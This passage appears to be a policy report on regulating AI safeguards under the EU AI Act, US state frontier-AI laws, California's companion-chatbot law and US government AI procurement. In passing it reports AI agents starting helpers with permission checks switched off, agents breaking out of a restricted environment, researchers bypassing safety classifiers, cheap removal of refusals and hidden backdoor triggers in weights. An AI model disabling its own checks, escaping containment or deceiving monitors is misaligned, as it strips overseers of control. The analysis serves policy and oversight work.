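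There is a good reason for the guideline's high bar. Thousands of companies adapt models to their own documents, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. Requiring a furniture shop to write technical documentation for a model it has lightly adapted would achieve very little, and a criminal who removes a model's refusals would not submit the documentation anyway.

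The guideline works less well when someone publishes a powerful model with its refusals removed. That change may significantly increase systemic risk, one of the Commission's own criteria, while using a tiny fraction of the compute. A short test of the model before and after the change would be a much better guide. The Commission could keep the compute figure for ordinary adaptations and add a separate rule for modifications that deliberately remove safeguards.

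The original provider should also assess an open-weight model's risks with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This wouldn't need a new law, because Article 55 already requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them against attack. But it wouldn't cover models below the systemic-risk threshold, which by the estimate above include Llama-3-70B.

### Ability gained outside the model

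Training compute also doesn't measure what people do with a model after they get it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rules focused on models become less effective as more of AI's progress comes from improvements outside the model. They call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three main kinds.

One is the extra ability a model gets from more computing power while it works on a problem. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in only 2% of attempts, and a program can check whether each one works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in 100 succeeds is

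1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Goemans and colleagues cite an open model with 4 billion parameters that matched o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, by generating and combining many lines of reasoning. A test that allowed only one attempt would make the smaller model look fairly harmless. Both models are old by now, but the method matters for regulation because it can narrow the gap between a closed model with safeguards and an open one without them.

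Another gain comes from the software around the model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system of this sort around Claude Code. Once someone has worked out such a design, others can copy it freely, even if the model's weights stay secret.

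The remaining kind comes from assets the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or special equipment. An intelligence agency with a private collection of software flaws might get far more out of a model than its developer could in testing. The difference is very hard to estimate because few people can run the experiment.

The Code's instruction to consider other software and computing power partly addresses this argument. But it covers only what a provider can reasonably foresee, and Goemans and colleagues say that developers can't predict everything their customers will build. The rules for systems don't cover all the remaining cases, because they depend on the type of use. A start-up that builds a much better vulnerability finder on someone else's model may have very few obligations under the Act, since finding software flaws isn't obviously one of the high-risk uses.

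Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if the companies that build on its models took on more of the responsibility. But the authors accept that rules for models will stay important, and that many of the best-known gains came from adding software to models already at or near the frontier. A weak model still limits what excellent tools can achieve. The authors argue that rules for models need additions because cheaper improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level doesn't change.

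Regulating every system would be impractical. Companies build language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer service agents on the same few models, and most of these systems add nothing dangerous. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the few that do would be hard to identify. They also consider monitoring by cloud companies, but privacy law and contracts limit this, and a cloud company may not be able to tell a hacker's heavy use of computing power from anyone else's. Rules for whole organisations can become box-ticking and have little effect on open-weight models.

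A narrower duty seems more promising. It could require builders to test a product and add safeguards before release only when the product does much better than the bare model on dangerous tasks such as writing exploits. Someone would still have to find these builders. For hosted models, the model's developer could help because it can often see which customers run unusual agents, unless they have zero-retention agreements. For open-weight models, a regulator might have to rely on public benchmarks and companies' advertising, which would miss builders who don't publicize their products.

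### Human oversight when another company runs the model

Once the high-risk rules apply, the software firm will have to design its hiring tool so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

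The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and suspend its use if it presents a risk. It must keep the system's logs and check the quality of the input data only as far as it controls them. This division of duties is fairly careful, and it does not require the hospital to retrain a model or adjust a filter that belongs to Anthropic.

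Knowing what to look for is harder. Suppose the hospital is hiring a virologist. Fable 5's biology classifier still diverts requests about virology to a weaker model, so a CV full of virus research might trigger it. The tool would then assess some applicants with one model and the rest with another. Anthropic shows a notice when this happens in its own products, but the hospital would see one only if the software firm had passed it on. A recruiter could reject any individual ranking and still not know that the comparison was unfair.

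To deal with this, the recruiter needs only information about the classifier, not control over it. The Act gives the software firm two ways to get that information from Anthropic. Article 53 already requires model providers to explain their models' limitations to companies that build on them. The high-risk rules will also require a written agreement between the system's provider and its suppliers, covering the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The Omnibus made suppliers liable to fines if they don't comply.

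Both have gaps. An agreement signed in January may not usefully cover a classifier that changes in August, so it should include a duty to report changes. The rule on agreements exempts free and open-source components but not general-purpose models, so a firm that downloads an open-weight model would apparently need a written agreement with a developer it has had no contact with. A related duty requires a company that sells a complete AI system to help anyone who turns it into a high-risk one, but the company can avoid this more easily, by stating clearly that customers must not make that change.

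A stop button is less of a problem for a hiring tool, because the hospital can just stop using it. An agent halfway through changing hundreds of patient appointments is harder to stop safely. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a copy of the Act's introductory text on oversight, states that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in limits that it can't override itself. A tool permission is this kind of limit. The requirement would rule out an agent that could start helpers with their permission checks switched off, as Mythos 5.1 did in rare cases. For agents, this part of the oversight duty will probably protect people more than having someone watch.

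Even a well-informed overseer may catch few problems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. The professional testers in Anthropic's coding experiment would have done well on such a checklist, but they stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

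Recruiters judging applicants may be much better or worse at catching errors than programmers approving commands. A hospital could test this by having the software firm plant clearly wrong recommendations among the real ones during a trial and counting how many the recruiters reject. If the true catch rate were 50%, a trial with 50 planted errors would usually measure it to within about 14 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell working oversight from a formality, and the trial would cost far less than most safety tests of the model itself.

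For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database, the Act also requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each person caught errors at the coding testers' rate and their mistakes were independent, the two would catch about 25% of errors. They would probably do worse in practice, since a false match that convinces one person is likely to convince the other.

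## US state laws on AI developers and chatbot operators

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating the companies that train the most powerful AI models. The laws mostly require a company to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. They grew out of a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Another California law, SB 243, covers companies that offer companion chatbots.

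### SB 1047 and other people's copies

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down before training it. They would also have had to take reasonable care, before releasing the model, to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

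The bill extended these duties to "covered model derivatives", including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company that published its weights would not have had to shut down copies controlled by others, which it had no way to do.

The duty of care had no such limit. A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm. In its testing, the developer had to consider "post-training modifications", which included removing safeguards and giving the model tools. The bill therefore assumed that a developer could judge in advance what strangers might do with its weights. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it, which suggests that developers can make this judgment at least roughly. Refusal training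 alone would have been poor evidence of reasonable care for an open-weight model.

The definition of a derivative listed copies with further training only if that training cost more than $10 million. It therefore left out copies trained to remove the model's refusals, which costs a tiny fraction of that. The omission was probably a drafting error, and a court might have treated such a copy as still the original model.

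The bill also addressed copies held by other people, through rules for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down whatever that customer was training or running. The rules would have missed most people who only ran a copy, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

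In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This second objection is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context, and the pathogen example is a problem for both. A year later, Newsom signed a law that used the same compute threshold and also didn't consider the setting.

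### The three laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and the final law dropped that requirement.

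New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. Its first version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

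All three laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on the text of the statutes in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

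| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
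| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Smaller developers of such models must also report incidents and publish basic information about each release, but the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that published the weights of a very capable model and then hid an incident would break the law without facing these fines.

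### How a framework reaches the safeguards

A framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks and uses outsiders to check that its measures work. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its models. The laws don't require particular safeguards, so a company could rely on any of the five layers.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, so its voluntary promises become enforceable. If a framework says that classifiers will screen all traffic to the company's most capable model, and the company leaves them off for customers of one cloud service, the state attorney general could sue. The same applies to a promise to vet customers or restrict an agent's tools. But the company writes the promises itself, and it can change them as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within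 30 days.

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" one. Each large developer sets its own criteria for what counts as substantial. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology classifier greatly changed what users could get from the product, but Anthropic's own criteria would largely determine whether such a change requires a new report.

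The definitions in California and New York law leave it unclear whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would count as one frontier model or two. Both states define an AI model as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is very close to the OECD's wording for an AI *system* and could include the classifiers. But a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which describes the weights.

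### Failures that nobody has to report

The laws define a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly than SB 1047 defined its equivalent. One kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which had fewer than 50 casualties, would have met neither requirement.

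Under California's SB 53, a failed classifier doesn't count as an incident unless it leads to the kind of harm the law covers. SB 53 was already in force when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, but nothing in the public accounts of the bypass fits the law's definition of an incident. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both counted a "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Anthropic could have argued that the bypass didn't meet that test, but it would have had to consider the question. New York's legislators removed the provision when they rewrote the RAISE Act.

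The laws also leave out most changes to a system prompt. They cover unauthorised modification of a model's weights, but only if it leads to an injury or death. The edit that made Grok talk about "white genocide" was unauthorised, according to xAI, but it did not change the weights or injure anyone. Leaving out such an edit seems reasonable for a law about catastrophes. The same condition is harder to defend for stolen weights, because a thief can run the model without most of its other safeguards. If someone stole the weights of Mythos 5, Anthropic would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it led to an injury or death. SB 1047 would have required a report of a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

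A deployer that gives an agent too much access has no duties under these laws unless it also trains frontier models. Suppose an agent with an overly broad credential accidentally wipes a payment company's records and causes $2 billion of damage. The damage is large enough to qualify, but an accidental deletion isn't theft or extortion and may not be a cyberattack, so the model's developer might not have to report it either. The laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

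One part of the definition does cover a failed safeguard even if no one has been hurt. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their restricted environment and into Hugging Face might come close to meeting this description, but exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception.

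### When another company hosts the model

Under these laws, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes selling access through a partner's cloud, so Anthropic keeps its duties when Amazon hosts Fable 5.

Anthropic may not learn about an incident on Amazon's cloud, because Amazon doesn't pass on the Fable 5 traffic. The reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York and Illinois, has good grounds to believe one has happened. Amazon has no duty to report an incident involving another company's model, although the states must accept reports from the public. A developer could close this gap with a contract that requires the cloud company to tell it about serious incidents.

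Hochul addressed a similar problem with modified copies in her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She wrote that a developer reporting an incident with a copy modified by an unaffiliated party could describe the limits of its knowledge. The final law's reporting rules, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, don't include that statement, but they let developers amend a report later.

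### Companion chatbots under SB 243

SB 243 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in autumn 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). It regulates the operator, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. A companion chatbot is one that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so the law excludes bots used only for customer service. The law has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers a two-person start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model.

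As signed, the law bars an operator from offering the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. For users it knows are minors, the operator must disclose that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

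An operator can meet all of these duties with layers it controls, even if it can't retrain the model:

| Duty | Safeguards that could meet it |
|---|---|
| Prevent self-harm content | System prompt or a classifier on answers, helped by the model's refusal training |
| Refer users to a crisis service | A classifier on users' messages; a system prompt is possible but less reliable |
| Remind minors to take a break | A timer in the app, linked to the account |
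| Prevent sexual images for minors | No image tool on minors' accounts, or a classifier on images |

The laws on chatbot operators match duty to control better than most of the rules on frontier developers do. A start-up that runs a chatbot on another company's model can add a classifier for suicidal messages without asking the model's developer. It could also undermine the model's training with a bad system prompt, as the AlienChat developers did.

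The duties towards minors apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, but the law doesn't clearly require operators to check ages at the account level. An operator that never checks may therefore have fewer duties than one that does. It is also unclear whether a statistical estimate of a user's age counts as knowledge.

Compliance will also be difficult to measure. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Suppose 1,000 users on each of two services express suicidal thoughts, and one service refers 900 of them while the other refers 400. If the state sees only the referral counts, the second service might appear to have fewer users in crisis. To tell the difference, the state would need an estimate of how many messages each service's classifier missed. An operator could produce one by having trained staff review a sample of conversations.

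Users harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Under the three laws on frontier developers, only the state attorney general can seek the fines. Private lawsuits may do more than the annual reports to expose safeguards that operators have documented but not implemented, because a court can examine what the chatbot told a particular person.

### The case for regulating companies

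The argument for SB 53's approach is that developers know their own systems best. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill set no particular standards and instead had developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and collecting the evidence needed for later rules.

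Differences between companies give lawmakers some reason to place duties on the company instead of requiring a particular safeguard. In 2025 xAI relied heavily on Grok's system prompt, while Anthropic was putting much of its effort into classifiers. A law that required one kind of safeguard would have suited one company and made little sense for the other. It would also have become outdated quickly, because a developer can retrain a classifier within weeks, whereas New York's law will take effect almost 22 months after legislators introduced the original bill. A duty on the company can also cover models it uses internally and hasn't released, which a rule about products would miss.

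These laws only partly follow that logic, because a company's duties still depend on how much compute it used to train a model. The first version of the RAISE Act also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's answers, if that training cost more than $5 million, but the final version does not. A large developer could therefore distil dangerous abilities into a smaller model that falls below the compute threshold, and the developer's framework would not have to cover that model.

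The main objection to California's SB 53 is that a company can publish a framework without showing that any particular safeguard works. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk and calls the law "foundational but limited". Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the results for each new model, but they don't have to publish how often a classifier misses harmful requests. They can also redact details to protect trade secrets or security. Some redaction is sensible, since a full list of a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers.

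Illinois's audits are the most serious attempt to verify what AI developers disclose. Supporters of the law told the Illinois Senate Democrats that it "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". Auditors will see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and must have access to technical expertise in frontier safety. They must check whether the company has complied with the law and assess its internal controls, but they don't have to attack a safety classifier or measure what gets past it.

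What such an audit can catch depends on how specific the framework is. Suppose one company promises that outside testers will spend 500 hours attacking its classifiers before each release, and another promises "appropriate technical measures". If the first company's testers spend only 400 hours, the auditor should report a deviation. The second company could pass with a much weaker classifier and no outside testing. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. However, customers and journalists can compare frameworks, and New York's requirement to describe measures "in detail" should help a little.

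The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and negligible for the largest developers. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That maximum would have been at least $10 million at the bill's own threshold, but it applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

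Whistleblowers may be a better source of information about failed safeguards, because an engineer can see that a classifier is switched off and people outside the company can't. California protects staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from such a risk. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's law has none, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

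States could ask for better evidence without choosing the safeguards themselves. They could require developers to give regulators test results for each product with its safeguards on, and to report serious bypasses and thefts of weights even if no one has been hurt. New York may be able to do some of this without a new law. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, the state's new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions of frontier models and their developers every year from January 2027, but it doesn't have to review other parts of the law, such as what counts as an incident.

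## US government purchasing and the dispute over military use

A government can also change an AI system's safeguards as a customer, by refusing to buy a product unless the vendor adds or removes a protection. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, wrote a standard clause for buying AI. Over the same months, the Pentagon tried to remove two restrictions from its contract with Anthropic. Both agencies began by demanding that the government be free to use AI for any lawful purpose. The effect of such a demand depends on whether the vendor's restrictions are in a contract, in software or in the model's weights.

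### What the first draft said about refusals

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". Under the next sentence, this didn't require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

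This wording assumes that a vendor's policies sit in the software around the model, where someone can switch them off. That is true of classifiers, system prompts and account rules, but refusal training also implements company policy, and it is in the weights. Read strictly, the draft prohibited systems from refusing but let vendors keep the training that makes them refuse. The most natural reading is that vendors could keep trained refusals but had to remove the other safeguards.

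On that reading, the effect would have varied widely between companies. Fable 5 would have lost the classifiers that separate it from Mythos 5, so an ordinary agency account would have had something close to Mythos 5 without the vetting. Grok 4, which got many of its refusals from a system prompt, might have lost most of them, while a company that had trained the same refusals into its model would have lost nothing. The draft counted an AI system's actions as "data outputs", so it could also have removed a vendor's limits on what an agent may do.

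Government users have a reasonable case for fewer refusals. A federal team that defends networks needs working exploits, and a public health laboratory needs help with pathogens. Civil servants have also been through more checks than the average member of the public. But classifiers protect against people other than the authorised user, such as a thief with a stolen login. A vendor could have met these needs by offering vetted access to particular teams, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do.

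The draft could also have made a developer break the safety framework it wrote under California's SB 53. If the framework promised to screen all traffic with classifiers, for example, GSA might have called that promise a discretionary policy because the company chose to make it.

### From the June draft to the final clause

GSA's second draft, published on 17 June, dropped both the ban on refusals and the "any lawful" licence. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the new licence covered only the purposes in the contract and the features the vendor sells commercially. An agency would therefore get the product with its normal safeguards. *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (Venable, 2026) shows that the clause's title also changed to refer to safeguarding data within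 large language models (LLMs), though many of its terms still concerned how the models behaved.

After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final version at the end of September. It is a "class deviation", which lets contracting officers use it while the formal rulemaking continues. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describe its terms, and neither mentions a return of the refusal ban.

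| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI provided or used under a GSA contract | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | Products the government buys in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must maximise use of models under US control | Foreign-control terms remain, with exceptions for fully open models |
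| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Contractors must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government can suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within seven days of identifying the change | Within seven days, or as soon as practicable in an emergency | Within seven days |

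The final clause generally takes precedence over a vendor's policies and terms of service, but a classifier keeps blocking requests regardless. Without the refusal ban, the clause gives an agency little ground to demand that the vendor turn the classifier off.

Precedence matters more for account controls. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, so a vendor's staff could read government conversations only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft kept limits on human access. The final version allows access for security and support companies, but only as far as the contract requires. A developer that normally sends flagged conversations to human reviewers may have to justify each review. That restriction is reasonable for sensitive government data, provided that somebody inside the agency reviews the flagged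 conversations instead.

The government can run automated tests of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The March draft specified testing the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which is the right target because it includes the prompt, the classifiers and the agency's own settings. Agencies can still test that system under the final clause by using their ordinary accounts. But the government would also have to hire skilled attackers to measure resistance to jailbreaks.

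Another useful requirement in the March draft drew much less attention. Systems that do intermediate processing would have had to record "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale". When Fable 5 passes a request to a weaker model, the agency could see from this record that a different model answered and why.

### Whether a reseller can tell that a safeguard has changed

The contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that reduces "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" or makes the system's answers worse. Few AI rules deal so directly with safeguards that change while the product keeps its name. The rule is harder to follow when the contractor is a reseller or an integrator, because someone else makes the change.

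Suppose a firm sells an agency a document assistant built on Fable 5. The firm could have read Anthropic's announcement of the August biology update, but without the rates of missed harm it couldn't have told whether it owed the government a notice. The new cyber classifier in July strengthened a guardrail, but the extra false alarms may have counted as making the product worse.

A change to a system prompt is harder to notice, especially if the firm resells a finished chat product, because the vendor can edit the prompt at any time without notice. A firm that uses the developer's API writes the main system prompt itself, so it should know about any change to it.

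The firm could look for changes by sending the same harmful requests every week. If an update raised the share of requests a classifier misses from 5% to 10%, the firm would need about 430 requests in each round to have an 80% chance of noticing, by the usual statistical standards. But hundreds of requests for exploits or pathogen instructions would look like an attack, and the developer might well suspend the account. The firm would therefore need the developer's permission to test, and it could instead ask the developer to promise notice of changes.

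Under both earlier drafts, the seven-day period started when the contractor identified the change. If the final clause works the same way, a reseller that never checks for changes would not have to report any.

Contractors objected to this kind of duty throughout the consultation. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, submitted *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes the association's argument that "contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control". The software company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for another company's model. This objection is reasonable for the model's weights and the developer's classifiers, but weaker for the prompts, tools and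 permissions, because a platform usually sets those itself.

According to Holland & Knight (2026), GSA's June draft had separate terms for developers, system operators, integrators and service providers, which the main contractor would pass down the supply chain. The final version drops these roles. Contractors now pass the terms to subcontractors that both work on the AI and handle government data, and must use "best efforts" in vetting those subcontractors. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, had asked for a similar approach, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

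That principle makes sense for protecting data but works poorly for reporting changes to safeguards. When an agency uses Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud, Amazon handles the government data, so the terms would apply to Amazon. Anthropic decides when to loosen the classifier, but it may fall outside the clause's definition of a subcontractor because it never receives the data. The duty to report could then apply to Amazon but not to Anthropic, which knows when the classifier changes.

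GSA could fix this by requiring contractors to get whoever controls each safeguard to promise notice, even if that company sees no data. The clause already requires contractors to supply guidance and technical help where compliance depends on how the LLM is configured. Buying directly from the developer also reduces the number of companies in the supply chain. GSA expanded its own agreement with Anthropic in October, with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

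The June draft required earlier notice of some changes. Contractors had to give 30 days' notice before swapping a model provider, weakening data protection or modifying an LLM to comply with a foreign government's rules (Parker Poe, 2026). A developer can plan for those changes, but it couldn't sensibly wait 30 days to block a jailbreak that people were already using.

### DeepSeek, open weights and foreign control

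Bans on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, show why it matters whether a buyer gets a service or a copy of the weights. DeepSeek runs a chat app and website and, according to its privacy policy, stores users' data in China. It has also published the weights of its main models, which anyone can run on their own machines.

Early in 2025, Texas banned the DeepSeek app from state-issued devices. Australia told its federal departments to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services", a phrase that might also cover a downloaded model. The case for banning the app is strong because an official who pastes a draft contract into it sends the contract to a company that must obey Chinese law, and no setting on the official's phone changes that.

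None of this applies to weights on an agency's own server. The prompts stay there unless other software sends them out, and DeepSeek can't read them or change the model. Microsoft treated the app and the model differently. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees weren't allowed to use the DeepSeek app, while the company was offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its own cloud.

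The weights carry whatever DeepSeek trained into them. The model might slant its answers about Taiwan, refuse too little, or follow instructions hidden in a web page. In principle, a developer could also train a model to write insecure code when it sees a particular phrase, and a buyer would find it very hard to detect this by inspecting the weights. An app ban doesn't reduce any of these risks for an agency that runs the model itself. Testing the model and strictly limiting what it can access would reduce them, though neither would reliably find a well-hidden trigger.

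Under GSA's final clause, contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control terms down for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the weights, code and training data. The exception doesn't cover open-weight models, which come without the code and training data, presumably because outsiders can inspect a fully open model for hidden problems but can't do this with weights alone.

This targets the right layer, since the weights are the only thing from a foreign developer that remains. "Control" is a misleading word, because the developer's control ends when somebody downloads the file. The exception also depends on someone doing the inspection. A large model may be trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, so in practice an inspection would consist of automated searches. A malicious developer could also publish a dataset slightly different from the one it used, and repeating the training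 to check would be very expensive.

Nvidia warned that the June draft would shut out open models, because a publisher of free weights has no contract with the government and can't accept its terms. The final version mostly avoids this because it doesn't treat a publisher that never handles government data as a subcontractor. For a foreign open-weight model, the terms presumably apply to whichever company runs it for the agency.

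### What vendors must disclose about "unbiased AI"

The neutrality terms in GSA's drafts came from a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order allows agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and politically neutral. Under it, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

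Under that exception, a developer that writes a political slant into a system prompt can comply by showing users the prompt, but one that trains the same slant into the weights has no equivalent text to show. The order partly accounts for this by letting vendors be transparent by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and it discourages agencies from demanding the weights.

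In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-26-04, which tells agencies how to carry out the order. At a minimum, agencies ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask about training, system prompts, content moderation, bias test results, and any changes made by companies between the developer and the buyer. An agency that asks only for the minimum may therefore never see a system prompt.

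The Pentagon issued its own templates for these requests on 20 October. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon accepts in its guidance that companies closer to the developer in the supply chain will generally have more information. This is more realistic than GSA's June draft, which required a contractor to "ensure" the neutrality of a model that it might only resell.

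A copy of a prompt is useful only if it matches the one in use, and xAI's published prompts for Grok did not match in July 2025. An agency could ask the vendor to log the prompt version used in each session, so that an auditor could later compare the log with the agency's copy. The agency could also ask the product a fixed set of questions every week. This would detect a new political slant more easily than a weakened biology classifier, because questions that test for slant are harmless, while those that test the classifier could get the account suspended.

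GSA has since cut most of the "unbiased AI" language from its clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Vendors face the same uncertainty, so a cautious one might train its model to avoid any subject an official could call ideological.

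### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about two prohibitions in the company's contract terms. Quoting the later court ruling, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes them as bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Anthropic had loosened its other terms for national security customers.

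In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also cancelled a $200 million contract, according to Newsday.

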